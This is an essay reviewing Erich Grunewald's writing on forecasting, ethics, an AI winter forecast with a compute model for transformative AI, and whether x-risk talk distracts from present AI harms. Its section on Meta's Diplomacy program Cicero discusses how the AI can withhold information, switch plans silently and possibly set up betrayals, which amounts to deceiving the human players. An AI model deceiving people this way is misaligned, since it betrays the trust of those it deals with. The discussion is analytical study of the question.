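# Erich Grunewald's essays on AI risk, forecasting and effective altruism

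## Who Erich Grunewald is and how they came to write about AI

Erich Grunewald is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should steer the development of AI. They are a Senior Researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to its staff page *Erich Grunewald*, and work on US export controls on AI chips and the security of AI data centers. Before that they were a programmer, with degrees in computer engineering and interaction design from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They also edit and write for The Substrate, a blog about AI hardware, according to AI Frontiers' author page *Erich Grunewald*. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (November 2026), which they wrote for the blog, uses the case of one Singaporean company to explain how restricted chips reach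 Chinese firms.

Grunewald's personal writing is older than their policy work and covers many more subjects. Since 2021 they have posted essays on their own website, the EA Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. They focus mostly on global poverty, animal welfare and the risk of global catastrophes. The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion site. LessWrong is an older community blog about how to reason well, where much of the public debate about dangers from advanced AI takes place.

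Forum readers' favorite posts by Grunewald include one on the risk of famine in Somalia, a literature review on whether a vegan diet is healthy, and a question about how many EA billionaires there would be in five years. For part of this period they worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to effective altruism. They stated in their Forum profile from that time that they write there purely on their own behalf, so the opinions in the essays are not an employer's.

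### Terms

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. Grunewald's essays focus on x-risk from AI, which people often contrast with current harms, meaning harms that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as biased decisions, job loss and surveillance. An AI winter is a collapse of interest in AI and funding for it. Grunewald counts a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment as an AI winter.

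Some of the arguments depend on computing power. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. Researchers keep finding methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Forecasters account for this by measuring compute in 2022-FLOP, the amount that the same training would have needed with 2022 methods. If methods become ten times more efficient than in 2022, a training run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 10^27 2022-FLOP.

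Export controls here are the US rules that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. AI chip smuggling means moving controlled chips into China, usually inside servers, in breach of those rules.

The last two terms come from forecasting. A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A forecaster is calibrated if the claims they give a 70% probability come true about 70% of the time.

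### Early essays on forecasting and ethics

In March 2021 many European countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of reports of rare side effects. Grunewald thought the suspensions "stupid" and wrote a post against them that ended with four forecasts for 1 July. After that date they scored the forecasts in *Scoring My AstraZeneca Predictions*.

| Forecast for 1 July 2021 | Probability | Outcome |
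|---|---|---|
| Experts will agree that continuing would have saved more lives than pausing | 95% | True |
| Most of the suspending countries will have resumed | 90% | True (at least 10 of 16) |
| The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will have approved the vaccine | 95% | False |
| An elected official in one of those countries will have admitted the suspension was a mistake | 70% | False |

Grunewald got two of these four forecasts right, while the probabilities implied about 3.5. The forecasts have a Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and what happened, of 0.35. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. This is a poor result, though four forecasts are too few to show that a person is badly calibrated. If all four probabilities had been right and the events independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 6% of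 the time.

Grunewald was harder on the misses than on the hits. They called the FDA forecast "bad and lazy". As they remembered it, they had mostly deferred to Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users' median date for approval was 16 April, and had known little about the company's troubled dealings with the regulator. On the fourth forecast, they had ignored how rarely officials admit mistakes while still in office. They were more generous in marking the first forecast "true". That forecast was about an expert consensus, and Grunewald supported it with the European regulator's statement that the benefits outweighed the risks and a few estimates, including a preprint's finding that the suspensions in France and Italy would cause at least ten times as many deaths as they prevented. This is decent evidence that the suspensions caused deaths, but weaker evidence that experts agreed they did.

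Where does a number like 95% come from in the first place? One technique is the equivalent bet test, which the writer Julia Galef adapted from Douglas Hubbard and which Grunewald examined in *How the Equivalent Bet Test Actually Works*. Their example, from 2021, was the claim that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Imagine two offers. One pays €10,000 if Russia invades; the other pays €10,000 if a six-sided die lands under four, a 50% chance. Suppose you prefer the die. Then your credence is below 50%, and you try again with worse odds, say a roll under three, which is 33%. If you now prefer the bet on Russia, your credence lies somewhere between the two. Switch to a ten-sided die and a roll under five, which is 40%. If you can't choose between the offers any more, your credence is about 40%. (Grunewald gave no figure of their own, so they get neither credit nor blame for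 the invasion of February 2022.)

Grunewald was puzzled about why the test should work, since it adds no evidence about Russia. They considered whether the imaginary money made them search harder or think more honestly, and decided it mostly didn't. Their explanation was that forming a credence and describing it are separate steps, and that the test helps with the second, when a person has a vague feeling of confidence and needs to put a number on it. A person can therefore use the test to put a very precise number on a poorly founded belief. One reader disagreed, suggesting that people confuse what is true with what they want to be true, and that a bet gives them something else to want. If so, the test also improves the belief itself. Grunewald acknowledged in a footnote that they were relying only on their own experience.

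They soon began attaching credences to philosophical claims too. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Its supporters often point out that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick backed then-unpopular causes that are now widely accepted, such as women's rights and the protection of animals. In *Doubts about Track Record Arguments for Utilitarianism*, Grunewald (2022) granted that the early utilitarians did better on such questions than Immanuel Kant and his followers. But they gave a 70% chance that people exaggerate the difference, and a 75% chance that the difference is very little evidence about whether utilitarianism is sound.

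On the first claim, Grunewald noted that Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and supported a "vigorous despotism" in the colonies, and that Kant wrote outrageously racist things but late in life also argued forcefully against slavery and colonialism. They made several arguments against the second claim. Saying that utilitarianism is true because believing it had good results assumes that results are what count, which is the point in dispute. The sample is also only a handful of people. Nationality is a Confounder, a third factor that could explain both the beliefs and the results, since the utilitarians were British and the Kantians German. Ideas about reform seem to have been circulating in Britain already. Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1792, 77 years before Mill's book on the subject, and the parliament of Ireland passed an animal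 welfare law in 1635.

The confounder is the most interesting of these arguments and probably the least well supported. Grunewald conceded in a later Forum comment that they had searched mostly English-language sources. Such a search would find English pioneers whether or not Germany had its own.

Readers found other gaps in the essay. One pointed out that a track record can still be used to answer the charge that utilitarianism defeats itself in practice, and Grunewald agreed. Another, rohinmshah, asked what could ever count as evidence for a moral theory if good results don't. Grunewald said they hadn't thought this out properly, then suggested that everyone's avoidance of pain is a reason to think pain is bad. When rohinmshah replied that slavery and war are human behavior too, Grunewald answered that those are not universal. *Track Record Arguments in Normative Ethics* (Dung, 2025) later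 reached a conclusion close to Grunewald's, but not the same. It concludes that track record arguments can in principle support using a theory as a guide to decisions, but face additional obstacles when used to argue that the theory is true.

### Notes on a Diplomacy-playing AI

Grunewald's first long essay on an AI system, from December 2022, was about Cicero, a program Meta AI had announced that November to play the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven powers fight over early-20th-century Europe, and between moves the players negotiate in private, form alliances and sometimes betray their allies. Cicero had played 40 online games against 82 people, scoring more than twice its opponents' average and placing in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

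Grunewald explained in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* that Cicero has two main parts. A strategy model chooses a plan based on the board and the conversations so far. A dialogue model then uses that plan, the board and the earlier messages to write to the other players, and filters remove messages that contradict the plan or make no sense. The strategy model learned largely by playing against copies of itself. In a game of alliances, such copies can drift into a style that no human partner would understand, so Meta's researchers trained the model both to win and to play like a person. The dialogue model was small even then, with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020.

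Meta's promotional video presented Cicero as fundamentally honest. Grunewald accepted this in a narrow sense, because the training pushed each message to match the program's plan at the time, though about 7% of generated messages failed to match in Meta's own data, before filtering. But Cicero can leave things out. It can also switch plans seconds after announcing one and continue the conversation without mentioning the change, which looks just like a lie to the other player. The pseudonymous writer Gwern went further and suggested that training may favor "honest" statements that happen to set up an advantageous betrayal later. Grunewald found this plausible, but pointed out that the dialogue model took no part in that stage of training, so any such tendency would have to be in the choice of plans.

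Several people who worry about AI thought Meta's Cicero project was reckless. Grunewald broke the complaint into separate questions and concluded, with low confidence, that Cicero was not a marked advance in strategy, deception or persuasion. Grunewald thought it was good at Diplomacy, and guessed that it was better at tactics than at least 90% of tournament players. But they found no new insight behind this skill, which they thought came from applying reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to a game where deception and strategy help players win. They also believed that Meta gave too little attention to existential risk, but didn't see Cicero as new evidence of this.

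This reasoning seems to me to pass too quickly over the fact that a system can do something new and worrying with old methods. Someone who fears what AI can do has little reason to care whether the technique is original. Grunewald named the most likely exception, combining a planning system with a language model, but leaned towards thinking it didn't matter much.

In the essay, Grunewald also speculates about how transformative AI (TAI) might be developed. Programs like Cicero learn in simulated worlds, and a simulation rich enough to produce TAI might cost too much to build, or might itself require TAI. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on when TAI might arrive, had argued that this probably won't stop anyone, since simpler worlds may teach a lot and some problems are easy to pose but hard to solve. Grunewald noticed that Cotra's reply assumes that skills learned in a simple world carry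 over to the real one. Cicero could not settle whether they do, because generating messages took too much computation for Meta to include conversation in the self-play.

Grunewald closed by forecasting when AI would play Diplomacy with negotiation at a superhuman level. Their 90% interval ran from spring 2023 to spring 2027, while the median date among Metaculus users was May 2024. Grunewald thought this wouldn't require a breakthrough, but was less sure that anyone would make the effort.

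### Whether expertise helps in forecasting AI

By the spring of 2023, AI had become one of Grunewald's main subjects, with "Against LLM Reductionism" and an essay in which they put the chance of an AI winter at 5%. Grunewald had a programmer's training and a blog but was not an authority on machine learning, as they acknowledge at the start of their notes on Cicero. They have also written about how much a lack of such expertise should count against a forecaster.

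People in Grunewald's circles usually doubted that experts could forecast well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from experts and informed laypeople, and according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, the experts forecast terribly. Tetlock's team later won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency so easily that the agency canceled the remaining rounds. The people with the best records in such contests are called superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament, discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that brought superforecasters and subject experts together to estimate the risk of global catastrophes. The AI experts failed to persuade the superforecasters about AI. Someone argued on the EA Forum that this should count against the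 experts, because the CIA had expertise in geopolitics and still lost to superforecasters.

Grunewald replied that the two fields differ. Everyone grows up with news and books about geopolitics, so a layperson already has a passable picture of how it works, which was not true of AI. Anyone can also take a base rate from past wars and elections, but AI has few clear precedents. Finally, forecasts about AI concern highly technical systems that do not exist yet, while the basic elements of geopolitics stay the same.

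Some evidence supports the idea that the value of expertise depends on the topic. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over spans of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders, so expertise can help even within geopolitics. On AI, Grunewald cited one early result, by way of the blogger Scott Alexander. The superforecasters' median guess for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, while GPT-4, released in 2023, seems to have cost about $60 million. Grunewald added the fair caveat that forecasts of little change tend to fail sooner than forecasts of a lot of change, so early results were bound to favor the experts.

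The forecasting contests of 2026 set people against AI systems, so they test Grunewald's claim only indirectly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. According to de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on another benchmark.

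These results weaken the first of Grunewald's reasons, because a language model is a generalist that has been trained on technical work on AI and so starts with some knowledge of the field. The other two reasons still hold. A lack of precedents makes forecasting harder for both people and machines, and a contest whose questions resolve within months is weak evidence about forecasts of systems that are years away. De Neufville's own case fits Grunewald's view rather well, since a year earlier de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and now works with an AI forecasting company, had suspected that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting.

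## March 2023: the forecast that AI investment would not collapse

In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Grunewald published a reply to William Eden, who had argued in a long Twitter thread that AI was in "a classic bubble scenario" and heading for another winter. Eden gave three main reasons. First, he thought AI systems were too unreliable and too hard to understand, and that most of the economic value lies in work where 99% correct isn't good enough. Second, he thought they wouldn't get much better, because chips were no longer improving at the old pace and the world could increase computing power at most 100-fold. Third, he thought they wouldn't earn much, because they suited cheap, unimportant tasks and an AI answer cost perhaps three to five times as much as a web search.

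In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald (2023) put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, "with all the robustness that having written a blog post inspires". They disclosed that they would probably lose their job in AI governance if a winter came. They would still have been relieved, because they thought humanity was completely unprepared for transformative AI.

### Earlier winters and unreliable systems

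AI has had two winters, traditionally dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Before the first, Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would do any work a person can do, but researchers failed to deliver even adequate machine translation. The second followed a boom in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules and didn't scale. Grunewald concluded that money left the field mainly because the results were poor, and that good results would have attracted investment even in a recession. The question for the 2020s was therefore whether AI would meet investors' expectations.

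This lesson is less reassuring than it looks, because expectations rise along with results, and many investors can be disappointed even when a technology succeeds. Grunewald points out in a footnote that British railway shares lost about 60% of their value between 1845 and 1850, although the railways permanently changed the country.

On reliability, Grunewald answered that people judge AI by its newest and most impressive abilities, which are always shaky, and stop noticing the older ones once they work. Grunewald's example was sorting lists of single-digit numbers. Two years earlier, the pseudonymous researcher janus had given GPT-3 this task with 32 worked examples, and it correctly sorted 10 of 50 lists of five numbers and none of the lists of ten. With a prompt that looked like computer code, it sorted 38 of 50 lists of five and 2 of 50 lists of ten. Grunewald gave ChatGPT five lists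 of ten numbers and it sorted all five. Five trials can't establish reliability (a system that succeeds 55% of the time would pass them all about one time in twenty), but they do show a large improvement on 2 out of 50.

Self-driving cars were a hard case for the forecast, because companies had been promising them for over a decade. Grunewald explained the delay by arguing that driving consists of many subtasks, and that a car has to do nearly all of them well before anyone will trust it. The last 10% is much harder than the first 90%, so the technology looks almost ready for years. Grunewald accepted this as a minor reason to expect an AI winter, since the most valuable uses of AI are complicated too. But investors had not abandoned self-driving cars, and funding exceeded $12 billion in 2021, above the average of the previous decade. Also, mistakes in many other complex tasks aren't deadly,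 so people will use imperfect systems for them.

### The compute model

Against Eden's claim that hardware gains were exhausted, Grunewald offered a simple model of how much compute AI companies would be able to put into one training run. The model assumes that 10^35 2022-FLOP is enough for TAI, a figure borrowed from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had imagined what one could do with that much. The largest models at the time had used about 11 orders of magnitude less. Three trends close the gap:

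- The computation that a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 to 3.1 years until 2030, and half as fast afterwards.
- Algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every 4 to 25 months. This range comes from image recognition, and Grunewald made the times 50% longer for transformers, the type of network behind language models.
- Spending on the largest training runs doubles every 6 to 10 months until it reaches $10 billion.

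The model gave a 50% chance of TAI by 2040 and 80% by 2045. Grunewald also tried a lower threshold, based on a Metaculus forecast of 10^28 to 10^33 FLOP for the largest training run before world economic growth first exceeds 30% a year. With this threshold, the median date moved to 2029, which Grunewald called "terrifying".

The table below is a reconstruction of the calculation, not Grunewald's own working. It starts in 2022 with a training run of 10^24 FLOP that cost $5 million, and shows how many orders of magnitude each trend adds by 2040. The central column uses doubling times of 2.1 years for chips and 8 months for spending, and a halving time of 15 months for algorithms.

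| Trend | Slow end | Central value | Fast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Spending | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.8 |

The central values add up to about 9.5 of the 11 orders of magnitude and reach the threshold around 2045. That is five years later than Grunewald's median, perhaps because the model used different starting values or combined the full ranges differently. If the threshold is set at the middle of the lower range, the reconstruction gives about 2030, close to Grunewald's 2029.

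Spending makes no difference to the range, because it reaches the $10 billion limit by about 2031 even at the slow end. If the other two trends keep their central values, the fast end for algorithmic progress gives TAI around 2033 and the slow end gives it in the 2060s.

Matthew Barnett objected to this in the essay's comments. He argued that researchers had measured the rate only for computer vision, that the range was very wide, and that nobody understood well what drove the progress. It might depend on ever more experiments, and so slow down when companies ran short of researchers or hardware. Barnett thought that extending the trend gave "a false impression of high confidence". Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the source of the range, offers him some support. It found that an earlier estimate of the pace could vary about tenfold depending on whether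 one measures progress towards an easy target or a hard one.

Barnett was right that the assumed rate was uncertain, but it now seems more likely to have been too slow than too fast. A halving time of 15 months means methods become 1.7 times as efficient each year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about 3 times. It also puts the yearly improvement in chip price-performance at about 1.3 times, or a doubling every 2.6 years, which is within Grunewald's range.

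Ajeya Cotra's much more elaborate model of 2020 had the same weakness. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version of the model, expected compute, adjusted for better methods, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had based mainly on one paper about image recognition. The central values in Grunewald's simpler model imply growth by a factor of about 7 a year until spending reaches its limit, which is closer to the actual figure.

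### Whether a 50% fall is a winter

The forum user titotal objected that the dot-com crash probably met Grunewald's definition of a winter, yet nobody calls the years after it an internet winter, because people used the internet more and more. titotal put the chance that AI investment would fall by half at more than 30%, and thought an "AI autumn" of steady investment, wide use and slower progress was more likely than a winter. Grunewald conceded that the definition was loose, but had chosen it to be charitable to Eden and to show that a winter was unlikely even by that standard.

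The concession helps against Eden, because a true winter must be less likely than the loose version, but it doesn't justify the 5%. titotal's figure for the same event was at least six times as high, and one of Grunewald's footnotes gives a reason to take it seriously. It reports that corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen by 49% from 2014 to 2015. The market was far smaller then, and a few big deals could move the total, but the fall was within a percentage point of counting as a "winter", and hardly anyone remembers it. Given that precedent, 5% over almost seven years looks too low for a fall of this size, even if it was reasonable for a winter in the ordinary sense.

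### What could cause one

Grunewald named three causes as the most likely if an AI winter did come. Scaling might stop producing large improvements, so that a GPT-5 trained with much more compute and data would not be very impressive. AI might fail to generalize beyond the kind of data it had learned from, which Grunewald compared to being able to write another Romantic piece but not to invent Romanticism. Or companies might run out of good data. Paying people to write more would hardly help, since Grunewald estimated that a budget equal to ten engineers' salaries would take about 6,000 years to double the training data of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Grunewald expected companies to use AI-generated text instead.

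AI progress shows no sign of hitting a wall so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up coming in April 2024. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), a graph that OpenAI published in November 2026 of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training "shows remarkable acceleration". The worry about generalization is also harder to maintain. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous question about how hard certain problems are to solve even approximately. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, saw a completely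 new construction in the proof.

Money isn't among the three constraints, but it may be more serious than they are. The forum user aogara pointed out in 2023 that training costs had risen tenfold every two years, which would mean $100 billion runs by 2032, or three times Google's whole research budget at the time. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes a similar argument by Kokotajlo. If spending grew as fast until 2030 as it had since 2020, the largest run would cost $500 billion, more than technology companies can afford. Kokotajlo therefore expects "a bit of an AI winter" if AI hasn't transformed the economy by the end of the decade. Grunewald had argued that investors were mostly not betting on TAI, since they would otherwise have put far more than a few hundred million dollars into a single company, but this argument gets weaker as the sums grow.

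### The predictions so far

Annual investment has not halved. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put corporate investment in AI at $252 billion for 2024, with private investment up 44.5% on the year before. Hundreds of start-ups have raised $100 million or more, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. The main US index of chip stocks did lose a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). But Grunewald's forecast is about annual investment, not share prices. Falling share prices can reduce investment by making it harder to raise money, and the forecast still has about three years to run.

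Eden's point about search costs has not held up well. Grunewald predicted that cheaper chips alone would make running a model like GPT-3.5 about as cheap as a search query in three to six years. The *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance on one common test fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. Cheaper chips explain very little of this. Grunewald was right that the cost would fall but much too cautious about how fast, because the forecast assumed no algorithmic progress in running models.

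Grunewald was too optimistic about profits. He expected ChatGPT and many similar products to be profitable within one to two years, noting that the hardware cost about $1.60 per user per month and a subscription cost $20. OpenAI had reportedly forecast revenue of $1 billion for 2024. It was on course for $3.7 billion but expected to lose about $5 billion that year, according to CNBC's *OpenAI sees roughly $5 billion loss this year on $3.7 billion in revenue* (2024). A product can earn more than it costs to run while its maker loses money on training the next model, so the loss doesn't strictly refute the prediction, but it does show that Grunewald's comparison left out the largest expenses.

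Grunewald also gave a chance of more than 30% that companies building products on top of other firms' models were overhyped. Their example was Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters and had just raised over $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026), and a buyer won its platform at auction in December with a bid of just over $32 million. The example was well chosen, but Grunewald expected more general AI systems to make such companies obsolete. The essay didn't consider the danger of lawsuits like those Character.AI had faced over the deaths of underage users. Grunewald was right that such a failure wouldn't set off an AI winter.

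### How much compute TAI needs

The model's most important number, the threshold of 10^35 2022-FLOP, is also the hardest to check, but new figures on compute and efficiency can be used to estimate how far AI has come towards it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

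To convert this into 2022-FLOP, one needs the rate of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

C = k log F + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, which share the same methods, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

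At this rate, methods become about 1,300 times as efficient in four years, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 10^29 2022-FLOP. The reconstruction's central values for the same four years give a run of about 2 × 10^26 FLOP and methods only 9 times as efficient, or about 2 × 10^27 2022-FLOP. Most Claude models thus used less raw compute than the forecasting model predicted for the largest runs, but better methods more than made up for the difference.

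The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, depending largely on which generation of Llama supplies k. A single yearly multiplier can also mislead because many improvements help more the larger the training run, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* But even 50 times a year would bring a run of 10^26 FLOP only to about 6 × 10^32, well short of 10^35.

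If the central estimate is about right, AI was proving famous conjectures with roughly a millionth of the compute that Grunewald thought would probably be enough for TAI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research. It is hard to believe that systems like these are six orders of magnitude away from TAI. But they haven't transformed the economy yet, and proving theorems is not the same as running factories or hospitals, so the threshold may still be some way above 10^29. Apart from its lowest part, Grunewald's alternative range of 10^28 to 10^33 now looks more plausible than 10^35.

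Even if 10^35 is right, 2040 looks late, because algorithmic progress alone, at sixfold a year, would cover the remaining six orders of magnitude in just under eight years, by about 2034.

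## Late 2023: does concern about extinction distract from present harms?

If TAI could arrive within two decades, as Grunewald had estimated, it makes sense to discuss whether it might end in catastrophe. By the summer of 2023, many critics of the AI industry thought this discussion was doing harm. The discussion had grown quickly that spring. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and eight days later an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's best-known researchers, left Google in May to warn about AI. On 30 May, researchers and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

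Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, called the fear of extinction "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the real problem for regulators. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, said the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on now. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

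Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues were among the few critics who explained how the distraction would work. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, they argued that governments pass only so many laws in a year, and that public attention gathers on a few subjects because people take cues from each other about what to focus on. They added that the two concerns could conflict directly. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might make sense against a rogue superintelligence but could get in the way of rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. They didn't object to research on x-risk, only to making it a global priority.

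In a December 2023 essay, Grunewald praised the Noema piece for at least proposing a mechanism, and complained that nearly everyone else, on both sides, had just asserted an answer. People who said the two concerns could coexist had no more evidence than the critics. Attention is finite, but x-risk might take it from subjects unrelated to AI, or might make people more curious about AI's other harms. Grunewald disclosed being closer to the people worried about x-risk.

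According to a footnote, Richards and colleagues worried in their Noema essay only about distraction from problems outside AI, such as climate change. This is a misreading, since they also named privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers.

### Five kinds of evidence

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in late October 2023, was the only major piece of Western AI policy since the surge of interest in x-risk. If x-risk was crowding out other concerns, we would expect the order to neglect them, but it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, electoral interference and several other present-day issues.

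The UK's AI Safety Summit in November was some evidence of crowding out, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to x-risk. Grunewald accepted this, but gave the summit less weight than the executive order because an international meeting is a natural place to discuss global risks. The organizers had given much the same reason in advance. His reason is fair, but the executive order has a similar weakness. Nobody knows what it would have contained if x-risk had stayed obscure, and a bill is easy to introduce.

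The second kind of evidence was Google searches since January 2022, which Grunewald used to estimate cause and effect. In their model, general interest in AI (A) affects both interest in x-risk (X) and interest in some other topic (Y), such as algorithmic bias, while X may also affect Y. If the effects are linear, the model is

X = aA + u

Y = bX + cA + v

where u and v stand for everything else that moves the searches. The number that matters is b, which is how much Y changes when X rises and A stays the same. A negative b means distraction.

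The estimate of b is trustworthy only if u and v are independent, meaning that nothing apart from general interest in AI pushes interest in both topics up or down together. This is a strong assumption. A Senate hearing could lead people to search for both extinction and algorithmic bias on the same day, even if it did little for searches about AI in general, and the model would attribute the interest in bias to x-risk. Grunewald said that the model was not accurate, that it probably missed such confounders, and that this made the evidence weak.

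They ran the model on fourteen topics. The table lists the four for which the 95% interval excludes zero, with all figures in standard deviations. The last column compares searches after the surge with searches between ChatGPT's launch and the surge.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of x-risk | 95% interval | Change after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily M. Bender, linguist and AI critic | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 | −0.1 |
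| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |

These effects are modest. A rise of 0.3 standard deviations takes a topic from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of its own range. Grunewald named copyright as the only possible case of distraction among the harms, and noted that the word covers far more than AI. But the interval for "AI ethics" is also entirely below zero, so two of the four subjects in the analysis show a small negative effect. The clear positive effects are for a critic and an advocacy group. Perhaps the argument about extinction gave critics a bigger audience without making people more curious about the harms they study. The estimates are too uncertain to establish this, and searches for both copyright and "AI ethics" rose strongly overall.

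The model may also understate distraction, because Google searches measure general interest in AI imperfectly, and whatever they miss probably raises both X and Y, which pushes b upwards. As a check, Grunewald confirmed that interest in x-risk appeared to increase searches for most well-known AI safety advocates, such as Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, but a model with this bias would show the same result.

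Grunewald's third measure was Twitter/X followers. AI ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the surge as before it. Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog AI Snake Oil, had sudden jumps in followers. Follower counts again measure the audience for critics, who were in the news partly because they were arguing about extinction.

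Grunewald looked at grants by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics groups. In 2021, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years, or about $0.11 million a year. In August 2023, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $0.44 million a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from about $0.33 million to $0.55 million a year. MacArthur gave the League $0.5 million in 2023, though possibly before the surge. In November, ten foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over how long. Grunewald pointed out that grantmaking is slow, so these figures are evidence against an immediate loss of funding but don't rule out a gradual one.

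The last comparison was with environmentalism. People who reject the distraction claim sometimes say that nobody accuses climate activists of distracting from overfishing or habitat loss. Grunewald doubted this reply, even though it favored their own side. They thought that hardly anyone cares about the environment's present problems but dismisses its long-term ones, and that the few people who do so also complain that climate change takes all the attention. Perhaps more people should complain, since air pollution contributes to about 10% of deaths worldwide, and its share has fallen in richer countries but not in the poorest. These figures don't show whether concern about the climate slowed progress, so the comparison supports neither side.

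Together, the data make a sudden collapse of interest in current harms very unlikely. They are much weaker evidence on whether current harms would have received even more attention without the talk of extinction. Grunewald himself concluded only that there was "some reason" to think that no distraction had happened so far.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) later cited the essay as "suggestive empirical evidence" in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They broke the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talk about x-risk: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. For each, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of x-risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They found most of these links unsupported. For example,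 California's governor had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They granted that some trade-offs exist, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

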